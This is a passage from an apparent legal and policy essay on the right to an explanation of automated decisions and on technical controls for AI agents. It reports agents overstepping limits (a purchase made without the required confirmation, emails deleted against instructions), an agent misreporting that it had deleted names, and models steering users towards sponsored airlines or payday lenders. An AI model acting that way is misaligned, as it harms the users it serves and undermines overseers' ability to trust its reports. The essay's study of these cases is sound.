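A linear pricing model might value a 90-square-metre house at €550,000 and add €5,000 for each further square metre. That one-line formula fully explains the price to the owner. In a large neural network, the effect of one input may depend on thousands of others and may even reverse as they change, so its output cannot be explained this simply.

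Larger rule-based and statistical models fall between these extremes, and the AP thinks organisations can make them partly transparent. Some techniques estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision. Others find changes to the data that would have produced a different decision, as the Court suggested for credit profiles. But in its draft the AP cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, and it tells organisations that they may have to add information of their own.

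The AP knows of no technique that seems sufficient for explaining opaque models, and it expects an organisation to determine before deployment whether it can explain its decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) infers that organisations using such models for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their obligations.

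In the AP's view, a language model's account of its own answer does not count as an explanation either, because the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. In the draft's example, reported by PPC Land, a model answers that the root of 9 is 3 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how the model produced its answer.

If the AP keeps this position in the final guidance, the right to an explanation will partly serve to limit which models an organisation may use. A bank could not let an agent built on a large language model refuse loans by itself, because the bank could not give the applicant the explanation the law requires. It could use the same agent to draft letters or to collect documents for an employee who actually makes the decision. The restriction would not help an applicant who uses an agent built on the same model to look for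 a loan.

### The AI Act and a pending change to the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles a person to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer of an AI system about the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and access to education. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system need not have decided alone, so a job applicant could use Article 86 when a manager relied on a ranking program, even if the manager was involved enough to take the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

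It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says the requirements on Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a claimant might argue that it began to apply in August 2026, along with much of the rest of the Act. A deployer would answer that the article presupposes a high-risk system, and that the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Anyone planning to rely on Article 86 would be safer assuming the later date.

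A separate European Commission proposal in the same reform package, made in November 2025, would recast Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of the circumstances in which organisations may take solely automated decisions. A company could then treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government warned that some of the amendments went beyond streamlining and threatened core principles of data protection. Members of the Dutch parliament were still meeting rights organisations and national regulators about the proposals in spring 2026 (Staten-Generaal, 2026). The proposed change would permit more automated decisions but keep the right to contest them and the duty to explain them.

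### Similar rights in North America

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. These notices are much shorter than the explanations the Dutch regulator has in mind, and they need not describe how the lender's model combined the reasons.

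Quebec's private-sector privacy law is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing whether or not they have a serious effect. A company must tell people that it has made such a decision about them. If they ask, it must also tell them which personal information it used and the reasons and principal factors behind the decision. They must have a chance to put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision.

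Businesses must comply with California's regulations on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. People will be able to ask about the technology's logic and how the business used its output in their case. Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's earlier AI law, also concerns consequential decisions about people. It is due to take effect on the same day, but it is unsettled how far the state will be able to enforce it.

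A Californian who is refused a mortgage will therefore be able to ask for an explanation. These laws seem much less useful if the same person's own AI agent picks a poor mortgage from several offers, because no lender has refused them.

### The case for explanation rights

In *Binary Governance* (2019), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski sorts the reasons for regulating algorithmic decisions into three kinds. The first concerns dignity. The second is that decision-makers ought to show that their grounds are legitimate. The third is practical, since scrutiny helps catch errors and bias.

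The argument from dignity holds even if explanations do not improve outcomes. A lender that rejects an applicant because of a probability, and says no more, treats that person as an item to sort, while giving a reason recognizes that the applicant may have an answer to it. Few people's dignity suffers when software recommends the wrong flight, but more is at stake when the decision concerns a benefit or a livelihood. In those cases, the harm may also extend beyond the person affected. PPC Land reports that the Dutch draft cites a Leiden researcher's warning that people who stop trusting automated processes come to distrust administrative and judicial procedures as well.

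A Finnish case, which PPC Land also takes from the draft, illustrates the demand for legitimate grounds. An automated system refused a man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Men and Finnish speakers may well have defaulted more often in the lender's data, but refusing him for his sex and mother tongue was objectionable even if the lender made no statistical mistake. He could not have learned these reasons from the refusal alone.

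The case also shows that a true explanation can hide discrimination. A refusal usually has more than one true explanation of the form "you would have succeeded if". The same man might also have received the loan with a higher income, so a lender could have told him truthfully about his income and left out the discrimination. The Court did not say who chooses the comparison when it made its suggestion for credit profiles. An applicant who wants to succeed next time needs to hear about income, while one who suspects discrimination needs to hear about sex and language. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, a philosophical paper, argues that the usual definitions are too loose to settle such questions. Even the bare fact that an opaque system made the decision would meet them, since it is meaningful information of a sort and answers a why-question. Defenders of the right need a stricter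 definition, and tying it to what a person must know to contest the decision, as the Court did, is a reasonable start.

People who contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it have to guess what to challenge. Without those reasons, CK could not have known whether to correct a wrong address, dispute the use of her age or accept that the assessment was fair. PPC Land reports that the AP also sees a benefit for organisations, because people who understand which factors count can better judge their chances and so make fewer pointless objections.

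A duty to explain also pushes firms to understand their own systems. This may be its most useful effect, because it does not depend on anyone reading the explanation. A company that must be able to account for a refusal has to keep records, test which factors matter and perhaps choose a simpler model. If this leads a lender to remove a factor it cannot defend, applicants benefit even if they never ask a question. The Dutch draft builds on this with what it calls explainability-by-design. Hogan Lovells describes the steps as choosing explanation techniques that suit the model, planning how staff will put the explanation into plain words, and reviewing the results with feedback from those affected.

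The pressure exists only if someone applies it, and CK's experience is discouraging. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, over a contract worth €10 a month. Many people also do not know they have these rights. The AP surveyed 1,480 Dutch residents and found that nearly two in five had not heard of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land. Critics such as Edwards and Veale conclude that individual explanations are the wrong remedy.

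Kaminski replies, in effect, that these critics are judging one part of the GDPR as if it were the whole. She reads the regulation as an accountability regime with two layers. Individuals have rights to information, to human intervention and to contest decisions. Companies must also assess risks before they begin high-risk processing, document what they do, in many cases appoint a data protection officer, and answer to regulators who can demand access to their systems. The explanation an applicant receives can be short and readable because the regulator can see much more. It can also make the applicant suspicious enough to complain to the regulator, which has the means to investigate. The Court's treatment of trade secrets fits this reading well, since the sensitive material goes to an authority and the individual receives a suitable part of it.

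Recent enforcement offers some support for her view. In August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824.99 million on Uber, which had used software between 2018 and 2022 to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the AP found that these decisions involved no meaningful human involvement and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. According to the AP, Uber has since changed its practices, but it has appealed, so the findings may be overturned.

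A regulator can also act without waiting for complaints. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the AP examined 29 debt collection agencies and warned in October 2026 that some were unlawfully making fully automated decisions. Agencies used algorithms to search the internet, including social media, for information about debtors and then calculated the chance of recovering the money. Few debtors would have found this out on their own. The AP wants the agencies to put a human in charge of decisions with serious consequences and to explain clearly to debtors how they use the algorithms.

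The defenders' case is therefore much stronger for the regime as a whole than for an individual request for an explanation. It also concerns people who face a decision by someone else. A driver locked out of Uber has an adversary, an obvious loss and a decision to challenge, while a person who delegates a purchase to an agent may have none of these.

### What a person who delegates can claim

Someone who uses an AI agent is a data subject too, because the companies behind the agent store what the person typed, what the agent remembered and what it bought. Article 15 entitles the person to a copy of their personal data and to know why the company processes it and who receives it. PPC Land reports that, in the AP's view, this includes data the company has derived, such as a score. Courts can enforce the right against large platforms. In April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that X,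 formerly Twitter, must give a user full access to his personal data. The ruling led Kathmann and Dassen (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, to ask the Dutch government what it means for Article 15.

A request of this kind might show the parent with the flight that the agent's memory describes the family as well off. That would be useful to know because the models in the flight experiments recommended the sponsored airline more often to users who seemed privileged. But even a complete copy of the parent's data would normally leave out the developer's standing instructions and its commission agreement with the airline, because these are generally not information about the parent.

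To reach the instructions, the parent would have to claim an explanation of the logic involved, and Article 22 is an obstacle to that claim. A somewhat overpriced flight is much less serious than a refused loan, and the agent probably did not take a decision about the parent, since it was choosing among airlines on the parent's behalf. Article 15 requires information on the logic "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which leaves room to argue for a wider duty. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not need to settle that question to decide CK's case, and it limited its answer to Article 22 decisions.

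A user in financial trouble might fare better. In CK's case, the Court relied on guidelines on automated decisions from EU data protection regulators. The regulators accept that targeted advertising usually has no significant effect on a person, but they make an exception where it exploits a known vulnerability. Their example is someone in financial difficulties who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans. An agent that learned of a user's debts and steered the user towards a payday lender, as most of the models did in the loan experiment, would come fairly close to that example.

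The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a firm that delegates work to an agent has no right of access under it, even if the firm loses money because its purchasing agent favours certain suppliers. The firm can negotiate audit rights and disclosure clauses before it signs a contract, which few consumers can do. Article 86 of the AI Act does not help firms or consumers with ordinary purchases, because booking flights and buying record players are not on the Act's high-risk list.

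EU consumer law comes much closer to providing the facts that the record-player buyer is missing. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, traders that let consumers search for products from different sellers must disclose the main parameters that determine the ranking of the results and their relative importance. The directive also bans showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertising or payments made specifically to obtain a higher ranking. A higher commission counts as such a payment if it specifically leads to a better position. The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to identify advertisements and who paid for them, and to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms. None of these duties depends on a serious effect or on the use of personal data.

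The ban on undisclosed paid ranking would cover much of what the flight experiments tested if it were applied to AI agents. An assistant that answers a question by listing three flights, with the sponsor's first because the sponsor pays more, closely resembles a search service, and the directive defines ranking without regard to the technology that produces it. It is less clear how the ban applies when an agent makes a purchase on instruction and shows the buyer only a receipt, with no results or ranking. A court might treat the agent's choice as a ranking with one entry, or fall back on the directive's general ban on hiding the commercial intent of a practice, but neither outcome is certain. The Digital Services Act raises a similar difficulty because it defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and distributes it to the public, which a private assistant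 may not do.

Even where these rules apply, they do not give the user an answer to a specific question. The trader must publish the general parameters, which do not explain why the agent chose a particular shop on a particular occasion. A consumer misled by a hidden payment may be able to claim compensation, a price reduction or the end of the contract, but must first discover the payment. Disclosure at the right moment may also achieve little, since labelling the e-books "Sponsored" had no significant effect on people's choices in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

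In principle, the common-law duty of disclosure has neither weakness, because a legal agent must volunteer material facts, and a secret commission on the principal's own purchase is clearly material. The difficulty is finding someone who owes the duty. Software cannot owe it, and selling a service does not by itself make the supplier a fiduciary who has agreed to act for the customer under the customer's control. A travel agency that agrees to act for the parent does owe the duty, and must disclose a commission from the airline even if it uses an AI agent to carry out the parent's instructions. If the parent subscribes to the same software directly, there may be no one with a fiduciary duty to disclose the same commission.

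## The argument that a right to an explanation is the wrong remedy

Extending the right to an explanation to people in the parent's position could fill this gap. Several scholars doubt that the right is worth extending, because they think it does little even for the borrowers and job candidates who already have it.

Edwards, a data protection lawyer, and Veale, a machine-learning specialist, made this case in *Slave to the Algorithm?* in 2017, the year before the GDPR began to apply. They argued that the legal right is narrow, that computer scientists may be unable to produce the kind of explanation the law requires, and that the work of using the right falls on the people least able to do it.

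### Edwards and Veale's case

They asked whether the right would have helped the people harmed in well-known scandals. In one case, the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites and recorded the advertisements that Google's AdSense system displayed. On one site, names associated with black people were 25 per cent more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. Software alone had apparently chosen the advertisements, so the case met Article 22's requirement of full automation. But it is hard to say that Google had made a decision about Sweeney, or that an advertisement she could ignore had significantly affected her. The harm also fell mainly on a group, whereas data protection law gives rights to individuals.

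The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions based on race, and these might support a claim to an explanation. But to rely on them, Sweeney would first have to know that the system had used race, and she might need an explanation to find that out.

Other people did not want an explanation. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, Costeja González complained that a search for his name led to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long ago repaid. He wanted Google to remove the link, and he won. He apparently did not care why the algorithm ranked the page so highly.

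The Court of Justice of the European Union has since removed some of the obstacles Edwards and Veale saw. *SCHUFA* extended Article 22 to many scores that a human formally acts on, and CK's case confirmed that the right to an explanation exists and ended the blanket exception for trade secrets. Both judgments left in place the requirement of a serious effect on an individual, which would still be an obstacle for someone in Sweeney's position.

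Edwards and Veale's technical objection has held up better. Any readable account of a complex model must leave things out, because if a simple version gave all the same results, the organisation could use it instead. They saw more promise in explanations built around one person's data. These can show which changes to the data would have altered the result, which people in the training data were most similar, what others who received the same treatment have in common, or how often the system is wrong in similar cases.

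Even so, an accurate explanation may be of little use. Edwards and Veale imagine an applicant whose data falls in a small pocket of rejections surrounded by acceptances. She could have been accepted with a higher or lower value on either of two variables. If she were told this, she would probably still wonder why the model had such a pocket. Real systems can have far more variables. LinkedIn has claimed to hold over 100,000 on each user, and many, such as how long someone takes to click, have no obvious meaning to a person reading an explanation.

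These methods may work worst for the people who ask for explanations. Someone who thinks a result is wrong is more likely than most to be a statistical outlier, and a simplified model leaves out outliers. Edwards and Veale raised this as a worry and noted that nobody had done the empirical research.

Edwards and Veale's main objection would hold even if every explanation were accurate and clear. They compare explanation with online consent, where people tick a box to accept a privacy policy they have not read and cannot negotiate, which gives the company legal cover but leaves them with very little control. A right to an explanation could also give people little control, because most lack the time, money and expertise to use it. Edwards and Veale call this the "transparency fallacy". Lawmakers may then believe they have solved the problem and stop looking for a remedy that works.

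### Other tools in the GDPR

Edwards and Veale thought the argument over explanations had drawn attention away from the rest of the regulation, including two other individual rights. Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and Article 20 lets them move data they have provided to one company to another.

Erasure is a weak way to change a model, because models learn from patterns across many people and withdrawing one person's data usually makes no difference. Edwards and Veale imagine a woman whose fitness tracker data matches a pattern that a model associates with a rare disease. To break the association, she would have to persuade many similar people to withdraw their data too, and the company might then have to retrain the model at considerable cost.

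The right to data portability offers a different kind of control, because someone who dislikes how one company profiles them could take their data to a competitor with a better model. But consumers rarely switch even their bank or energy supplier, and few could judge which model was better. Under EU regulators' guidance, the right also covers only data that people supplied or that the company observed, not what the company inferred from that data.

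Edwards and Veale had higher hopes for duties that apply whether or not anyone complains. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the design stage. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. Edwards and Veale expected this requirement to cover most machine-learning systems that make decisions about people. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation has not reduced, the organisation must consult the regulator, which can ban the system. These duties put the work on the organisation that has the information, while it can still change the design.

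They also suggested certification, which Article 42 encourages but does not require. A certifier could check how developers built the software, test its results against a standard, or assess the people and procedures around it. Standards could differ by sector, as they do for environmental labels.

Edwards and Veale acknowledged weaknesses in their alternatives. Regulators lack money and technical staff, and impact assessments can become a form-filling exercise that the public never sees. Privacy seals have a poor record, partly because certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify and risk losing those companies if they punish them. TrustE, one of the largest seals, overlooked major breaches by its members for years. In 2015 a court struck down the data-transfer agreement between the EU and the United States that relied on such seals. The alternatives share some of the problems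 of explanation rights, although they do not depend on each individual noticing a harm.

### From explanations to better decisions

Edwards and Veale (2018) asked in *Enslaving the Algorithm* whether a "right to better decisions" might serve people better. An explanation often comes too late for the person who receives it, who would usually prefer that the system had worked properly. They also doubted that people would ask for explanations, because few had ever used their existing right to see the data that companies held on them. Those who used it effectively were mainly journalists and insiders who knew how the company organised its systems.

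Even a determined individual might not find the problem. Most algorithmic bias is inadvertent, so no line of code reveals it, and researchers struggle to find it even with the whole dataset. It may show up only across all of a system's users. For example, outsiders could not even count the personally targeted advertisements that political parties sent to British voters. Volunteers installed a tool called WhoTargetsMe to record the ones they saw, but their records were partial and unrepresentative.

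Edwards and Veale therefore wanted organisations to investigate on people's behalf. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, but the person must first notice that something is wrong. EU countries may also let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation, but are not required to. Edwards and Veale proposed secure depositories where investigators could examine models and their data, based on the facilities where statistics offices let approved researchers analyse confidential records.

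They conceded that explanation "may be a good place to start", and found a better version of the right in a French law on decisions by public authorities. The law requires the authority to disclose how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where the data came from, how it weighted the factors in the person's case, and what operations it carried out. Unlike Article 22, the law applies even when the algorithm only assisted an official.

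Kaminski, whose account of the GDPR's two layers is one of the main defences of explanation rights, replied in a 2018 review for Jotwell. She admired Edwards and Veale's survey of the other tools but thought they dismissed individual transparency too easily. She warned that without some public oversight, the companies that write impact assessments and codes of conduct may capture the system meant to restrain them. She added that giving people reasons supports their dignity and the legitimacy of decisions. She thus answers the suggestion that assessments and certificates could replace explanation, but she does not show that many people will ask for explanations or be able to use them.

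### Seeing is not controlling

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a more general objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They argue that people who call for transparency sometimes treat seeing a system as the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. But controlling a system takes both an understanding of it and the power to change it, and an explanation provides at best some understanding but not that power.

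Even the understanding people gain from an explanation may not last. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), which restates the objection, points out that calls for transparency assume the system will not change while people examine it. People's lack of power is the greater difficulty. As Edwards and Veale summarise Ananny and Crawford's point, people must find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters, only to learn that they can do little about it.

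Defenders can accept all this and answer that the law has always paired explanation with a right to contest the decision, which is hard to use without reasons. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* likewise connects the need for an explanation of a particular decision to challenge and appeal. This reply is sound but incomplete. CK could not get even a final court judgment enforced, while the Air Canada customer won without any explanation. People need reasons mainly when the outcome itself does not show what went wrong.

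### An explained rule may still be unjustified

Suppose a lender tells a woman that it refused her a loan because she completed the application in under three minutes, and that past borrowers who did so defaulted more often. She now knows the rule, but she still cannot tell whether it is a fair way to judge her, or even whether it measures anything real.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two properties that people who call for explanations tend to conflate. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex for people to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they make sense. Describing the rules addresses only inscrutability. People usually rely on intuition to judge a rule described to them, often without realising it, but organisations value machine learning partly because it finds statistical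 relationships that defy intuition. A person may therefore have a full and accurate description of a rule but no sound basis for deciding whether it is justified.

Selbst and Powles had earlier defended the existence of the GDPR right, so this critique is hardly hostile. Selbst and Barocas want additional explanations of how the developers built the model and why it has the rules it does. For the three-minute rule, these might cover why the lender recorded the time at all and whether it checked that the pattern held for people who type quickly at work.

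A defender of the right would answer that nobody can judge a rule before knowing what it is. The Finnish man who was refused a loan because of his sex and mother tongue could see that something was wrong without knowing how the model was developed. Intuition works well for factors that the law already treats as suspect, such as sex and race, but much less well for clicks and completion times, which are common in large commercial datasets.

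### Who chooses the explanation

The objections so far assume that the explanation is honest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to use the explanation against it has no incentive to reveal how its model works, and good reason to make the refusal look impossible to contest.

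This would matter less if each decision had one correct explanation, because an expert could then catch a bank that gave a different one. Bordt and colleagues argue that decisions made by complicated models generally don't have one. There is no unique mathematical method for dividing responsibility for a result among the inputs, and the available methods disagree. Bordt and colleagues applied four of these methods to a single prediction that a model made about one person from twelve inputs. SHAP assigned a strong contribution to the first input, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth.

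Simple arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. Imagine a lender that awards 2 points for every €1,000 of income and 10 points for every year in the current job, and requires 100 points. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and one year in the job scores 70. SHAP explains a result by comparing it with those of a reference group, and the lender could choose either of these:

| Reference group | Average income | Average years in job | Average score | Shortfall due to income | Shortfall due to job |
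|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | €50,000 | 2 | 120 | 40 | 10 |
| Applicants from the same district | €30,000 | 6 | 120 | 0 | 50 |

The applicant is 50 points below average in both comparisons. The lender can truthfully blame her income or her short time in the job, depending on the group it chooses. If its treatment of income were legally doubtful, it would have a reason to choose the group that lets it blame her time in the job. This lender's formula is simple enough to publish in full, which would expose the choice, but a lender with a complex model has no such formula.

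Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve the law's purposes in adversarial settings. They argue that examiners would do better to test the decisions directly. A society unwilling to leave this much discretion to companies would, in their view, have to forbid opaque models and use ones people can understand from the start. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, reach a similar view and call explainable AI "fool's gold", though they admit that an interpretable model may be less accurate.

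The defenders' best answer is that a regulator, a court or an expert can check what the company told the individual. A written explanation also commits the company to an account that later evidence may contradict. These safeguards give some protection against false explanations, but much less against a true one that the company chose because it was convenient.

### Applying the objections to AI agents

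All these critics have decision subjects in mind. Their objections apply differently to a principal, who chose the agent and can give it new instructions.

The complaint about burden is stronger for agents. A rejected borrower has one important decision to investigate, while someone who uses an agent every day may have hundreds of small ones. If an agent makes twenty choices while arranging a trip and each explanation takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes forty minutes, perhaps longer than booking the trip would have taken. The explanations may also miss occasional steering, which shows up only across many purchases. Unlike a one-time loan applicant, a regular user can look back on a series of purchases, but the investigators that Edwards and Veale wanted could compare far more of them.

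An explanation can come too late to help. An agent can complete a non-refundable purchase before its user has read anything, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan can at least reapply. But people delegate to agents repeatedly, so an explanation of one mistake can help them give better instructions later. An agent can also explain a purchase before making it.

Ananny and Crawford's point about power is weaker here because the user can instruct the agent. The parent booking a flight can tell the agent to compare all airlines, or can cancel the subscription, whereas a loan applicant cannot instruct the bank's model and may have few other lenders to turn to. Portability seemed a minor remedy for the applicant, but it might help the parent move the preferences stored in the agent's memory to a competitor. However, the developer's instructions outrank the parent's, and the new agent may run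 on the same model. The parent also needs to know which instructions will help, since asking for a comparison table worked far better in the flight experiments than appealing to the agent's loyalty. The provider can also rewrite the system prompt overnight, and an explanation that was accurate before the change would then be out of date.

Selbst and Barocas's objection is weaker too, at least for everyday tasks. A lender's rule must be fair by public standards, and applicants may be unable to apply those standards to a strange statistical pattern. But an agent's choice must suit the person who asked for it, and the parent is well placed to judge whether a cheaper flight with a long stopover would have been better. This advantage disappears when people delegate because they lack expertise. A small firm whose agent rejects a supplier because of an odd pattern in the supplier's delivery records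 is as puzzled as the woman refused a loan for filling in a form too quickly.

Bordt and colleagues' objection is the hardest to apply to agents, because delegation is partly cooperative. The user and the provider both want the agent to book the right date and spell the passenger's name correctly, and neither gains from a misleading account of an ordinary mistake. Bordt and colleagues also note that someone who expects to keep dealing with the same person has a reason to explain things correctly, since bad explanations will eventually lose that person's trust. A provider that depends on monthly subscriptions is in this position more than a bank that turns an applicant away. But Bordt and colleagues add that the recipient must be able to test the explanations. The record-player buyer has no reason to test them, and so has little chance of discovering that the provider deserves less trust.

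The parties' interests conflict over commissions, and the user may be less prepared for this than a rejected borrower, who expects the bank to defend itself. The user thinks of the agent as a helper and may take its account at face value. The agent could truthfully say that the partner shop had the record player in stock, charged less than the $200 limit and offered quick delivery, without mentioning the commission or the cheaper shop.

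But whether a commission exists is a much simpler question than why a model preferred one shop. Bordt and colleagues' argument depends on the provider being able to choose among many defensible explanations for the same result from a complex model. The size of a commission and the price at another shop each have one correct value. A rule requiring the provider to state them would leave it far less room to choose a convenient truth than a general duty to explain the purchase would.

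## Limits, confirmations, records and tests as technical means of control

A duty to disclose commissions works only if providers comply, but a bank can enforce a spending limit whatever the provider does. Desai and Riedl rely on protections such as spending limits when they argue that the software and payment systems around an AI agent can restrain it more firmly than the law restrains a human agent, without anyone having to see inside the model.

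### Interfaces, permissions and spending caps

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request information or an action from another in a fixed format. The developer lists the available tools in the system prompt. When the model writes a request in the right format, the surrounding program intercepts it, makes the call and gives the model the result. An agent without a payment tool therefore cannot pay for anything, unless another tool, such as a web browser, lets it do so.

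Desai and Riedl imagine a historian, Marla, who asks an agent to acquire references to an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that competing pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million, and tries to buy it. Her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that it could not buy the book. For smaller mistakes, Marla could have her bank alert her to any payment above $250 and then ask her card company to stop it. She could also contest a payment later and seek to have it reversed through a chargeback.

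The credit limit works because it is outside the model. A user who only types a limit into the request depends on the model to follow it, and models miss instructions. Desai and Riedl mention a security researcher at Meta whose agent did not follow her instructions about archiving and deleted her emails. If her email program had let the agent archive messages but not delete them, the error would have done little harm.

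*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such external systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining drivers. Its proposals include oversight layers, which let a user intervene in an agent's actions, and rollbacks, which void or undo them afterwards. Both are useful even if few people adopt them.

An API protects the interests of whoever runs it, which may differ from the user's. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which it accused of disguising its agents' shopping as human browsing. Desai and Riedl cite the dispute to show that outside parties will want to know when they are dealing with an agent. But Amazon also has its own shopping agent, Rufus, and a shopper whose agent cannot enter Amazon's site is less able to compare prices.

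Caps and alerts also show the principal only that a payment took place, how large it was and who received it. A purchase below the cap, such as the $185 record player, sets off no alarm, and a bank is unlikely to reverse a payment for working goods just because another shop was cheaper. Desai and Riedl expect shops and customers to shun agents that cause many returns and chargebacks, but a partner shop has no reason to complain about an agent that keeps bringing it business.

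Desai and Riedl accept that current safeguards do not solve conflicts of interest. They want developers, who commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, to add loyalty and disclosure to these aims. Such training would address steering directly, but users cannot see whether a company has done it or how well it worked.

### Explaining a plan before acting

Desai and Riedl present explanation before an act as their more novel proposal, and the urgent parcel shows how it would work. The document must reach a distant office by 9 the next morning, and the user has set no price limit. An AI agent might choose FedEx and send the user only a tracking number, an arrival time and a cost of $150. If the user asked for a reason, the agent could reply that the request was urgent and had no price limit. The user could then judge whether the agent had stayed within its authority and write a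 better instruction next time, but it might be too late to save money on this parcel.

Under the proposal, the agent would explain its understanding of the task before any step it could not reverse. The user could answer that the delivery was worth $100 at most, and the agent could switch to UPS. A plan can also expose mistakes unrelated to price. The article's sample message promises delivery before 10 a.m., but the deadline is 9 a.m. Desai and Riedl do not comment on the difference, which may be a slip, but a user who saw it in advance could ask for an earlier delivery.

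Users can check an agent's plan more easily than its reasons. A user does not need to know whether urgency drove the model's choice, as long as the plan gives the correct courier, price and arrival time and the agent carries it out. The receipt and the delivery will confirm most of this. The stated reasons are less dependable. Desai and Riedl warn that a model's reasoning text may not match how it produced its output, and that users can feel a false sense of comfort just because an agent has offered an explanation.

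Waiting for the user's answer may also cause harm. In the original example, the manager is on the phone at 3 p.m. If the last collection is at 5 and the manager is still busy, an agent that waits will miss the deadline. It could use FedEx unless the manager objected by 4.30, but that would treat silence as consent. Desai and Riedl say the best time for an explanation is an open research question. An agent could explain itself while planning, between planning and acting, after some or all of its steps, or only at the end.

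### When to ask for confirmation

OpenAI designed Operator to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. Desai and Riedl report that it nevertheless bought a dozen eggs for a *Washington Post* reporter, at $31.43 including delivery, without asking. The model's own safeguard failed, but the bank's credit card notification, which did not depend on the model, alerted the reporter to the purchase.

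An agent that confirmed every step would avoid this mistake but would frustrate its users, and they might as well do the task themselves. A simple comparison shows when a request for confirmation is worth making:

p × d × L > c.

Here p is the probability that the planned step is wrong, d the probability that the user would notice, L the irreversible loss, and c the cost of the interruption. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the manager would rather pay $100 than $150 for the parcel, that the manager would certainly notice the price, and that answering takes $1 worth of time. Asking prevents an average loss of $5, so it is worthwhile. If the possible saving were only $2, asking would prevent an average loss of 20 cents, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

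Adding more confirmations can reduce the protection each one gives. A user who receives forty requests a day may start approving them unread, which lowers d for all forty, including any that matter. With steering, d may be close to zero from the start, because a request to approve $185 at a partner shop gives the buyer no reason to object. A request that also listed prices at two other shops would be far more useful.

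Desai and Riedl distinguish requests for confirmation from questions about the scope of the task, which an agent can ask at the start. One question about a price limit could replace several later interruptions, but it would not stop the agent from steering purchases that fall below the limit.

### Records of what the agent did

Records allow someone to check an agent's work without interrupting it. Cheong and colleagues observe that the operating data companies now collect from agents is useful for debugging but far from sufficient to establish responsibility. They propose three kinds of record.

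Provenance documentation shows which company shaped the system at each stage. For the parent's flight booking, it could list the model's trainer and version, the host and its filters, and the developer who wrote the system prompt.

An auditor can use governance-chain logs to reconstruct how the system came to act as it did, from training to deployment, including any point where a provider's rule overrode the user. The logs might show, for example, that an instruction to offer only partner airlines overrode the parent's request for the cheapest seat.

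Conflict documentation is an explicit record of when a provider's rules or incentives override the user's goals. In the parent's case, it could show that the developer earned a commission on the ticket.

The software around the model has to produce these records, because the agent's own account cannot replace them. Cheong and colleagues describe a case from the study by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. The agent had removed them from a memory file, but they remained in the text of the current session.

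Even complete logs do not show why a model made its choice. In the flight experiments, the system prompt only suggested favouring sponsors, and many models did so on some runs but not others. A developer could leave the conflict record blank, arguing that no rule had overridden the user.

An investigator could learn more by replaying the logged request, say a hundred times with the hint about sponsors and a hundred times without it. Suppose the model chose the sponsored flight 70 times with the hint and 20 times without. The hint would account for about 50 of the 70 sponsored choices, although nobody could tell whether it had changed the parent's own booking. The investigator would need the same version of the model and the original search results, which would usually require the provider's cooperation.

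The provider usually also holds the logs and has little reason to volunteer any that reveal a conflict. An outsider may need a legal power to obtain them.

### The Medicare portal case

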